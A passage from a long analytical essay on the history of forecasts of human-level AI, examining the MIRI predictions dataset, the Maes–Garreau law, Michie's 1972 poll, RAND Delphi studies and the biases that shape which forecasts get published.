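Armstrong still claimed that forecasts cluster, writing that every group except the "others" had a clear tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But this range spans 15 years, while the paper's spanned ten, and a wider range includes more forecasts. The groups are also small. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts, which would make the 13% for "others" one forecast and the 27% for AI researchers six.

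The new table does not support the claim that experts and non-experts can't be told apart. If anything, it suggests that they differ. AGI researchers chose dates 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers did, and the "others" were much more likely to put AI over 75 years away. The groups are small, so it is hard to know how much of this is chance.

### Do people predict AI just before they die?

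Armstrong and Sotala also tested a less flattering theory, the *Maes–Garreau law*, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, proposed in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). Kelly wrote, "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point", which is the latest date within the forecaster's lifetime. The test doesn't use the misread column, so that error doesn't affect it.

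The idea came from Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, she looked up people who had publicly predicted this and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Brooks, the years matched for every person. She never wrote up the talk or kept the data. Kelly later gathered predictions of the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI would transform the world. His law required most of them to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, but he found that only half did, even when he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

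Armstrong and Sotala took 55 forecasts from the MIRI dataset, estimated when each forecaster would die, and compared that with the predicted date of AI. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them, the dates should cluster around their expected deaths. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasts were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would come that close by chance, so there is little sign of a cluster.

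A simpler count in the comments on *AI timeline predictions* is relevant to Kelly's wording of the law. It used only each person's earliest forecast and an assumed lifespan of 80 years. Of 46 people, 19 expected AI within their lifetime and 27 did not.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests the same idea with its edited version of the data and finds that age and distance were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.017, where −1 would mean that distance fell in perfect step with age. If everyone had predicted AI for the end of their own life, 70-year-olds would have given much shorter distances than 30-year-olds.

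Maes may still have been right about the people she studied. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer could save a person from death fairly directly, which human-level AI would not do by itself. The tests also cover only one form of wishful thinking. Comparing forecasts with life expectancy would not detect bias in a forecaster who wants AI soon to get funding or because it would be exciting.

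### Cleaning the data

AI Impacts (2015) published an edited version of the dataset, along with a page about it called *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The editors removed:

- summaries of large surveys, which they thought too different from individual statements
- repeated records of the same forecast from different sources
- forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart, a rule that would leave Good with at most two of his four
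- entries that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, where they couldn't correct the bias
- entries that didn't seem to be about general AI.

They also added some forecasts they knew of and ended up with 65 entries, down from 95. They listed the deleted entries on a separate sheet and gave reasons for most of the deletions. After these changes, the median of Armstrong's dates was still 2030, and the mean had moved only from 2040 to 2046. The mean is not very informative because a few forecasts for the very distant future pull it upwards.

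AI Impacts then replaced Armstrong's single date with two, which stay closer to what people said. One is the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that AI is more likely than not, called the *minimum probable year*. The other is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not, called the *maximum improbable year*. A statement can supply either date or both:

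- "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.
- "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives a maximum improbable year of 2050 and no minimum probable year.
- "AI will obviously exist before 3000" gives a minimum probable year of 3000 and no maximum improbable year.

Using the minimum probable year removes most of the trouble with "within 100 years". If two people in 2000 say "within 100 years" and "in about 100 years", both have a minimum probable year of 2100, so the 50-year gap disappears. The method can also include people who say only that AI won't come by some date, although the dataset still left out some of them, including Mitch Kapor.

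The new dates also have a weakness, because they depend on which year came up in conversation. Someone who expects AI by 2020 might be asked whether it will arrive by 2060 and answer yes, which makes their minimum probable year 2060, forty years later than they expect. The minimum probable year is therefore an upper limit on the date a person has in mind, and the maximum improbable year is similarly a lower limit.

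The median minimum probable year was 2037 and the median maximum improbable year was 2033, both a little later than Armstrong's median of 2030. The three ways of turning statements into dates thus gave medians within seven years of each other, although the choice of method matters a lot for some individual forecasts. Who made the forecast affected the median more. Among forecasts since 2000, the median minimum probable year was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

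### Whose forecasts these are

A careful reading of 65 forecasts can't correct for the forecasts that nobody collected. Muehlhauser, who had helped commission the dataset, later looked at who was in the edited version and found that three groups supplied about 70% of it:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
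| Other | 19 |

Muehlhauser's page lists 29 forecasts in the last group, which is almost certainly a misprint for 19. With 29, the total would be 75 instead of 65, and the first three groups would no longer make up 71% of it.

The five early scientists have to represent the whole field in the period the common view is about. The 18 futurists were a close-knit group. Many were active on the same mailing lists, such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed the singularity and using technology to enhance humans. The others regularly spoke or wrote to several people who were active on the lists. They probably influenced each other's dates, so their 18 forecasts contain less information than 18 from strangers would.

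Kruel, who shared many of the futurists' interests, chose a more varied set of people, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI researcher Nils Nilsson and the historian Richard Carrier, as well as Shane Legg. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people and asked each much the same question. They were to assume that politics and the economy went well and no catastrophe halted progress, and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Such AI might arrive before human-level AI in the full sense, because those fields leave out much of human intellectual work. Among the twenty people who answered completely, the median years were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

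These interviews make up about a third of a dataset that is supposed to consist of public statements, but the interviewees were answering a question and might never have published a date otherwise. Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the series as a survey. AI Impacts counts 27 of the interviews in the dataset and Muehlhauser counts 23, possibly because he put a few of the people in another group.

The interviews matter even more for the researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts reports 29 forecasts since 2000 by AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and it places 23 of the people Kruel interviewed in those two groups. If those 23 people's forecasts are all among the 29, nearly four-fifths of the dataset's researcher forecasts since 2000 come from Kruel's interviews, conducted over about two years. The 18-year gap between the two groups' forecasts would then largely reflect whom he chose to ask.

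The searchers were contractors working with MIRI, which helps explain whose forecasts they found. MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's co-founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a futurist who was very active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser thinks most of the 65 forecasts were the ones that were easy for these searchers to find. He suggests that people with friends in machine learning might have found a fairly different set.

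It isn't obvious which way this biases the dates. Futurists and AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the other groups, so starting the search in their circle probably made the collection look more optimistic. But people who take AI seriously enough to discuss it for years may also think harder about their forecasts, which could make their dates more accurate.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues called the search of the online literature exhaustive, but the 2012 blog post had called the list "necessarily incomplete". The earlier description seems more accurate. While reading for his own study, Muehlhauser found several qualifying forecasts that weren't in the dataset, and he suspected that more reading would turn up many others. A search of online sources is also likely to miss old forecasts that nobody has quoted or scanned.

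The searchers had also assembled much of the dataset without seeing the original sources, so some of the dates may have been wrong before Armstrong applied any rule to them. Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the dataset.

More recent collectors face the same problem, and some acknowledge it. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly LessWrong series by jessicata, describes its list as a convenience sample, meaning whatever was easy to find. It also favors specific forecasts about the near future because they can be checked sooner. That is a sensible way to choose forecasts for scoring, but it leaves out many people who expect nothing remarkable for decades.

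## Whether forecasts looked alike across the decades

If people in different decades all put human-level AI about equally far away, the dates they predicted must have moved later by about a year for every year that passed. In the edited MIRI dataset, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that public statements from before and after 2000 put human-level AI similarly far away, though the few from before 1980 put it unusually close. However, researchers polled in 1972 were no more optimistic than people in modern surveys.

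### Before and after 2000

AI Impacts measured the distance from the year of each forecast to its minimum probable year, the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The correlation between the year of a forecast and this distance was only 0.13, which means that later forecasters in the sample looked slightly further ahead. With about 60 forecasts, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.37. AI Impacts also warns that most of the forecasts come from only a decade or two, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run.

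AI Impacts then split the forecasts at the year 2000 and compared the shares of earlier and later forecasters who expected AI within a given number of years. Whatever the number of years, the two shares differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. For example, if half of the later forecasters expected AI within 30 years, between about 35% and 65% of the earlier ones did.

Statisticians often judge a gap like this with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It takes the largest gap between two groups, measured in just this way, and asks how often chance would produce one as large if both groups came from the same pool. The answer depends on how big the groups are. AI Impacts gives counts by type of forecaster that add up to 18 forecasts from before 2000 and 41 since. For groups of those sizes, the test detects a difference at the usual 5% level only if the gap is larger than

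1.36 × √((18 + 41) / (18 × 41)) ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percentage points.

Two samples of these sizes from a single pool would differ by at least 15 points about nine times in ten, so the observed gap of 15 points is no sign of a difference between the groups. But the test can miss a substantial change of opinion. If 75% of all forecasters before 2000 expected AI within 30 years and only 50% did afterwards, samples this small would usually fail to reveal it. The 15 points amount to fewer than three of the 18 earlier forecasts, so a few newly discovered old statements could double the gap or remove it. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that forecasters' expectations stayed the same.

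It also mixes different kinds of people. AI Impacts gives the median minimum probable year for each kind, shown here with the number of forecasts in parentheses:

| Group | Before 2000 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 (18) | 2042 (41) |

The AI researchers' median date became 63 years later. That is probably more than the time that passed between the early and late forecasts, because most of the researchers' early forecasts are from before 1971 and the dataset ends in the early 2010s. The futurists' median date hardly moved, so the number of years they expected until AI must have shrunk. If these figures are right, neither group kept predicting AI the same number of years ahead, and the totals are similar partly by coincidence. The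 groups are so small that chance could explain much of this, and AI Impacts labels the early medians as noisy.

The bottom row also shows that half of the statements from before 2000 gave a date of 2024 or later, so many of the old forecasts that people dismissed in the 2010s had not yet reached their predicted dates.

### Why failed forecasts look like the others

Armstrong and Sotala had inferred from a different comparison that recent forecasters could well be repeating old errors. They compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed, most of them made before the AI slump of the 1980s and 1990s, with the rest, and found an "uncanny similarity" in how far ahead the two groups placed the arrival of AI.

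AI Impacts thinks the inference is wrong because short forecasts fail sooner than long ones. Suppose thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, ten say human-level AI is 10 years away, ten say 20 and ten say 30. An analyst looks back at the end of 2010, when there is still no human-level AI.

| Distance | Made in 1980 | Made in 1990 | Made in 2000 | Failed by the end of 2010 |
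|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | due 1990 | due 2000 | due 2010 | 30 of 30 |
| 20 years | due 2000 | due 2010 | due 2020 | 20 of 30 |
| 30 years | due 2010 | due 2020 | due 2030 | 10 of 30 |

The forecasters in this example never changed their habits, but the failed forecasts still differ from the whole set. Half of them had a distance of 10 years, compared with a third of all the forecasts, and their average distance was about 17 years instead of 20. An analyst who studied only the failures would overestimate how optimistic people had been.

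For the failed forecasts to match the whole set, newer forecasters would have to forecast differently from earlier ones. Suppose that more people make forecasts in 2010, too late for any to have failed. At least 60 of them would have to say 10 years and 30 would have to say 20, and nobody could say 30 unless still more people gave the shorter distances. That is as many forecasts as in all the earlier years together, with an average distance of only about 13 years. A match between failed forecasts and all forecasts is therefore a sign that expectations have changed, although Armstrong and Sotala took it as a sign that they hadn't.

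The size of this bias depends on how far ahead people forecast and how much time passes between forecasts. If the sets of forecasts had been made a hundred years apart, every old forecast in the example would have come due before the next set appeared, and the failures would be a fair sample of the old forecasts. AI Impacts estimates that both lengths of time are typically around twenty years in the MIRI dataset, so the bias matters there.

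The match doesn't show that forecasters after 2000 had become more optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala judged the similarity by eye, from graphs that included only 15 failed forecasts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing those 15 with the other 80 would again need a gap of about 38 points to detect a difference. The graphs could look much alike even if the underlying distances differed substantially.

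### The six oldest statements

The clearest sign of change in the dataset comes from six statements made before 1980. All six put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole dataset is 30 years. If early forecasters had been no different from later ones, each statement would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

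This calculation treats the six statements as independent, like six coin tosses, but they probably weren't. The early AI researchers were a small group who knew each other and read each other's work, and one person could appear in the edited dataset twice. If some of the forecasters took their dates from the same conversations, the six statements amount to fewer than six independent tosses. Four tosses would all land on a chosen side about 6% of the time.

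The choice of 1980 as the dividing line may also be a problem. An analyst who tries several dividing lines and reports the most striking one will find a striking result by chance more often than the reported probability implies. AI Impacts explains that 2000 was a natural cut-off and that nobody chose it with the results in mind. It gives no such explanation for 1980, and the six statements look like something its researchers noticed while examining the data.

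The choice of dividing line probably doesn't matter much, because Muehlhauser found hardly any forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and a line almost anywhere in those two decades would produce nearly the same early group. But an analyst who looks at the data first can notice more than one kind of pattern. AI Impacts would presumably also have remarked on six unusually pessimistic statements, and the chance of all six falling on the same side of the median, whichever side that is, is about 3%. Allowing for near misses, such as seven of the first eight, would raise the figure a little more. The early statements still look unusually optimistic, but the evidence is weaker than the 1.6% figure would suggest.

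The test shows the direction of the difference but not its size, because a forecast of 29 years counts as optimistic just as a forecast of three years does. The well-documented forecasts by Good, Minsky and Simon were for roughly 15 to 35 years ahead, so the typical early forecast may have been only about ten years shorter than the typical later one.

The six statements also affect the comparison between forecasts made before 2000 and later ones, because they make up a third of the earlier group. If the two groups never differ by more than about 15 points, then at most about 11 of the 18 earlier forecasts can have been shorter than 30 years. The six statements account for six of those, which leaves at most five among the twelve forecasts from 1980 to 1999. So most forecasts from those two decades put AI 30 years away or more. The earlier group resembles the later one partly because it combines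 very hopeful statements from the field's first decades with rather cautious ones from the 1980s and 1990s.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Six public statements can't show what ordinary researchers believed, but a survey from June 1972 gives some evidence. Donald Michie, who directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at the University of Edinburgh, had brought together ten men, most of them AI researchers, at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell found in the conference archives that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. Michie asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans."

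Michie later sent the same questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* the following February, reports the results and describes the 67 as working in, or close to, machine intelligence. Powell's discovery of the trial run shows that Michie ran the poll himself, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* calls unclear.

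Michie published the answers as a graph, which gives roughly these figures for a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level":

| Time until human-level AI | Share of answers | When the answers fell due |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| More than 20 years, up to 50 | 32% | By 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 41% | After 2022 |

The largest group of researchers thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away, but almost none of the period's famous quotations come from them. If later writers had mostly quoted this group, early AI would have a reputation for caution.

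The middle of the scale was very coarse. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thinks there were only about five possible answers, and AI Impacts notes that none seem to have fallen between 20 and 50 years. Someone who expected AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50. McCarthy, who attended the conference, had told Michie in April that AI might take five years or five hundred, and no single answer on the scale could express that view.

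The median answer in the 1972 survey was 50 years. AI Impacts compared it with ten surveys from 2005 onwards and found that it was the third longest of the eleven medians. In the newer surveys, 20 to 40 years was common. The coarse answer scale exaggerates the contrast. If the views of people who chose 50 years were spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median would have been about 42 years. That is still at the upper end of the modern range, so this comparison gives no sign that researchers in 1972 were unusually optimistic.

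AI Impacts also makes the poll sound slightly more cautious than it was. It says that almost all the respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years, which contradicts its next statement that they were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more. More than a quarter chose 20 years or less, so "almost all" would be right only if "more than 20 years" meant "at least 20 years".

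Grace wrote in January 2015 that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong. This was correct at the time, because only the answers of 20 years or less had passed their predicted dates. The 50-year answers passed theirs in 2022 without a human-level machine, which raised the share that failed to about 59%. The remaining 41% were "more than 50 years", which has no upper limit, so they can't be shown to have been too early in any useful sense.

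The 59% of answers counted as failures were not all equally wrong. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, an answer of 50 years from 1972 would have been eight years too early, and an answer of 20 years 38 years too early. Grace reported that people surveyed around 2015 still gave at least a 10% chance to human-level AI by 2022, so the median answer from 1972 was still plausible more than forty years later.

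The respondents were not a random sample of computer scientists. Michie doesn't explain how he chose them or how many people didn't return the questionnaire. Grace counts 63 respondents where Michie gives 67, perhaps because four skipped this question. Powell shows that Michie filled his conference largely with friends and fellow insiders, and he may have found many of the 67 the same way. People close to the field had chosen to work on it and had a stake in its success. Selecting them would probably have made the results more optimistic, which makes the respondents' caution more striking.

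The date of the poll might have had the opposite effect. Michie knew before the June conference that the Lighthill report was about to threaten his funding, and some British respondents may have known too. Worry about funding could make researchers more pessimistic, but it could also make them talk up the field. There is no way to tell from the published results, because Michie didn't separate the British answers from the American ones.

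Besides dates, Michie asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced or would waste away if the field achieved its goals. Most respondents thought it would be enhanced. He also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". So many researchers took a powerful future AI seriously while expecting it to be decades away.

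Michie's own article shows how easily a scientist could be hopeful about AI without making a dated forecast. He listed seven abilities that a complete thinking system would need, such as making plans and recovering from errors, and wrote that complete systems "at the most primitive level" now seemed "not very far off". He then set aside the question of how long it might take to bring them near human performance. The only dates a compiler would find in the article are those given by the people he polled.

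Powell sees Michie's taste for numerical forecasts as typical of an AI establishment with a reputation for over-optimism. That description fits Minsky's 1967 statement better than Michie's poll. Michie did measure opinion, but he also wrote that there was no objective basis yet for predicting the rate of progress, and the opinions he collected were mostly cautious.

### Group forecasts from 1964 and 1973

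Eight years before Michie's poll, RAND had asked experts about the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, the organisers tell them how the group answered and why some members disagreed, and let them revise their answers. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. They worked in six panels, and each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

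The panel on automation considered a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. "Understand" meant only that it could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the last round, Gordon and Helmer told the panel that the majority expected such a machine eventually, but not for at least 20 years. A minority expected it sooner because they thought researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The final summary includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in its picture of the year 2000 but not in its picture of 1984. The panel's median forecast was therefore probably about 20 to 36 years ahead.

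This is close to the range of the famous statements from the same period, and clearly more optimistic than the results of Michie's poll. Informed people may have been more optimistic in 1964 than in 1972. But an IQ test is a much narrower target than the full range of human intellectual work. A panel member could have expected a machine to pass the test in 1990 and to match people across intellectual work in general in 2050.

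The RAND study is also weaker evidence than its total of 82 respondents suggests. The panels returned an average of 14 or 15 completed questionnaires per round, so the automation forecast represents the views of only about that many people. More than half of the respondents were RAND employees or consultants. Showing people the majority view and asking them to justify disagreement also tends to make their answers converge, so the group looks more certain than its members were at the start.

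Some disagreements remained. The automation panel was asked when a direct link between a human brain and a computer would extend a person's intelligence. The median answer was 2010, but a quarter of the answers were 1985 or earlier and another quarter were 2600 or later.

Experts consulted as a group could also be too optimistic, even after comparing their reasons over several months. Judging by a list that Gordon and Helmer arranged by median date, the panel on scientific breakthroughs expected automated language translators in the first half of the 1970s. Machine translation was one of the field's main projects, and the damning report on it came out two years after the study.

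The other early study, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), appeared in the same year as Michie's article. It also used the Delphi method, this time with AI experts. The researchers described hypothetical AI products and asked when each would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses would be possible and desirable.

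Powell quotes the study's description of a "strong mood of optimism" among those it surveyed, yet the study's abstract begins by calling machines "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. The two are compatible because an engineer can be confident about selling an automatic inspection system in ten years and have no idea when a machine will match a person. Treating enthusiasm about products as evidence of short timelines for human-level AI will therefore overstate how optimistic the field was.

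AI Impacts found a table of dates for human-level AI in this paper, but the figures appear to be Michie's own, so they probably don't independently confirm his survey. Grace thinks the original MIRI list included Michie's poll twice, once under his name and once under the names of Firschein and Coles, two of the paper's writers. The three studies therefore contain only one set of answers about human-level AI.

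### How a cautious field could supply six optimists

Michie's poll and the six early statements look incompatible at first. About 27% of the poll's respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. If six people picked at random from such a field each gave a date, the chance that all six would say 20 years or less is 0.27⁶, or about 1 in 2,600.

This comparison is a little unfair because we know only that the statements predicted AI in less than 30 years. Someone who expected AI in 25 years would probably have chosen 20 on Michie's scale, but some people who chose 50 may also have had a date below 30 in mind. If a third of them did, about 38% of respondents would have expected AI within 30 years, and the chance of drawing six such respondents in a row would still be only 0.3%.

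But the people who made public statements were not a random sample of the field. Twenty-seven per cent of 63 respondents is about 17 people, more than enough to have made six optimistic statements. If those 17 were more likely than their colleagues to write about the future, or if journalists were more likely to print what they said, the public record could consist entirely of optimists while most of the field expected a long wait, without anyone exaggerating or changing a date.

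Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the MIRI dataset as it then stood. She argues that if the 63 respondents disagreed with all eleven forecasters, the eleven would be the outliers. This is a good reason not to treat the famous forecasters as representative of their profession, but it depends on both groups speaking about the same period, which they mostly weren't.

Five of the six early statements in the edited dataset seem to be from before 1971, and the best-known ones date from around 1960. By the time of Michie's poll, researchers had seen machine translation fail and had spent a decade discovering how hard apparently simple tasks were. Michie wrote that people who worked in robotics research quickly stopped believing that what feels easy to a person must be easy for a machine. Some of the 63 respondents might have given much earlier dates if he had asked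 them in 1960.

A change of mood and a preference for quoting optimists could both have contributed, and the histories of individual forecasters don't show how much each mattered. McCarthy probably became more cautious during the 1960s, which supports a change of mood. Good kept moving his dates later, but his 1970 forecast was still only 24 years ahead, less than half the median in Michie's 1972 poll. The RAND panel's answer about IQ tests suggests that hopeful views were fairly common in 1964, although its narrow target makes the comparison uncertain.

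Grace leans towards thinking that views really changed, and that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days but soon reached something like modern views. On that account, the typical researcher was badly over-optimistic for perhaps fifteen years after the Dartmouth workshop. If selection explains most of the apparent change, the typical researcher may never have agreed with Simon and Minsky. A poll on human-level AI from around 1960 could show which account is nearer the truth, but Michie's is the earliest that Grace or AI Impacts knew of.

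## Why early dates are more likely to be published

Six optimists could have made a cautious field look optimistic if they were more likely than their colleagues to have their forecasts published. AI Impacts gives five reasons to expect this. It knows of no compelling reason for long-range forecasts to get more publicity, unless they are distant enough to be surprising. But there may be one, because after the first forecasts failed, researchers had good reason to keep early dates to themselves.

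### Surprising views and near dangers

People are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably isn't a good guide to what most people think. Authors want their books and articles to be interesting, so someone who expects human-level AI at about the same time as everyone else has little reason to write about it. This favours both unusually early and unusually late forecasts, such as five or 500 years ahead.

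Very late forecasts are often missing from datasets because people who think AI is remote seldom name a year. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which McCarthy and Minsky tried to make John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, more optimistic about thinking machines. Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could read print faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" and added that he did not know what was going to happen. Two years later Shannon wrote that the problem of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came at all.

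An early date also makes a forecast more alarming. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to warn people than someone who expects it in a hundred, and a publisher has more reason to print the warning. This effect favours only early dates. Journalists can also make an advance sound nearer than their own reporting suggests. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser guesses that the opening was just a hook.

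### What collectors leave out

The MIRI dataset included only Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, although *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) states both men's positions equally plainly. Someone searching for predictions that AI will arrive by some date will easily notice "by 2029" and overlook "not by 2029".

Kapor may well lose. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass in time (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020), even though the bet's rules are much stricter than Turing's. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, according to the rules quoted on the prediction-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, so the five-minute games that GPT-4.5 won in 2025 don't settle the bet. Leaving Kapor out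 would still be a mistake, because a record of what people expected has to include the people who were wrong.

If interviewers ask whether AI will come within a certain number of years and only the "yes" answers are recorded, the dataset can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending mostly on the number they chose. AI Impacts found that the original MIRI data contained several forecasts of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors had recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the others. Imagine ten people who expect AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years, with a median of 55. If an interviewer asks whether AI will come within 20 years, two say yes, and the dataset gains two forecasts of 20 years. If the interviewer asks about 70 years instead, it gains seven forecasts of 70 years, which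 is later than the group's median.

Even a careful collector cannot find forecasts that were never written down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will describe a world without it and probably not explain why. The median expected date is about 2050 for all ten writers, but about 2025 for the five who mention AI. Simon's forecast of machines capable of "any work that a man can do" comes from an essay of this kind, about companies in 1985. A colleague who expected such machines in 2020 could have written about the same companies without mentioning them.

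Collectors also favor dramatic forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By mid-August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve forecasts, and four of the five had missed. The 20% success rate is a fair score for loud forecasts with early deadlines, but the list would never include a researcher who quietly expects human-level AI in 2070.

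### Who joins the field

Optimists are also more likely to join a field. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, gave an example at a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that the problems were fun, he wanted to work on them, and he thought he could solve them in ten years. By 1984 he hadn't, and he said he might not manage it in fifty. Most people would rather not spend a career on a problem they don't expect to see solved, though fields also attract doubters, as Charniak's warning shows.

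AI Impacts points out that this sorting biases the record only because AI researchers make most of the forecasts. If optimists went into AI and pessimists went into chemistry, and both groups published forecasts about AI at the same rate, the combined record would still be balanced. Surveys don't remove the bias, since about 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at researchers in AI or artificial general intelligence.

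How much the sorting matters depends on how people reach their dates. General optimism can affect a hunch more than a calculation that a sceptic can check. Researchers may also give early dates because they know more about AI than other people do. Optimism and knowledge would each produce a gap between insiders and outsiders, so the gap isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Money, careers and the twenty-year forecast

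Researchers have sometimes admitted that money affected what they said. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." He feared it would happen again. His admission, which Muehlhauser quotes, is good evidence because he had nothing to gain by making it. But he didn't mention dates, and a researcher can exaggerate what a program does today without exaggerating how soon machines will match people. The pressure didn't affect everyone, either. McCarthy, for example, named no date in his 1973 memo.

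Much more money now goes into AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that the companies investing the most often make the most aggressive claims about timelines. Because the forecasts are used to justify spending that then makes them look credible, investors shouldn't count the two as separate evidence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests that shifts in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. That may be right, but a company that sincerely expects human-level AI in five years will also spend heavily and tell people why. Sarma and colleagues add that the spending is a sign of commitment, because a company that doesn't believe its own forecast stands to lose a great deal of money.

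Forecasters may have a career incentive to choose dates about twenty years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). Such a date gets attention at little risk to the forecaster's reputation, and it leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. About a third of the forecasts in the original MIRI dataset were for 16 to 25 years ahead, which is weak evidence for his idea.

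Bostrom's reasoning counts against very early dates as well as very late ones. He notes that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those less than fifteen years away probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Anyone who predicts human-level AI in five years therefore has to explain where the prototype is. The fear of being wrong may also be weaker than Bostrom supposes. Simon's chess forecast had failed by 1968, but he and Newell still won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975.

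### Do the incentives favour short timelines overall?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2019 that social pressures distort AI forecasts, especially towards short timelines. She said projects that promise quick results raise more money, and gave the example of the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. It received €1.3 billion from the European Union, though many people considered it a failure by 2013. She thought fear of a rival succeeding first could also increase funding, as it had when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project.

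Taylor also discussed how the field treats critics. When Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning, listed things that it couldn't do, some researchers answered that he should propose an alternative. If critics must have their own plan for building AI, people without one have to keep quiet, and the public hears mainly from people who think they know how to build it. Taylor concluded that many people had been duped, and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected general AI within ten years.

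Her critics mostly accepted that these pressures exist but doubted that together they create a bias towards short timelines. One replied that many people who expected AI soon worked for nonprofits and had no product to sell. Another commenter answered that think tanks and universities also benefit when a technology seems momentous, because governments then want their advice.

A stronger objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures to predict long timelines. A researcher who says that human-level AI is far off, but that narrow AI will transform the economy, gets most of the prestige and avoids awkward questions about what happens when machines match people. Another critic reported that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who thought them more scientific and worried that hype would make the field lose credibility and funding. Some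 of the researchers who had argued with Marcus said publicly that general AI was a long way off.

Taylor replied that an analyst could also include the opposing pressures. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original claim, because listing the incentives on one side doesn't show which side is stronger. Incentives also don't show whether a forecast is right. In 2025, one commenter looking back at the discussion conceded that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their motives, had been right that others underrated it.

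### When early dates became embarrassing

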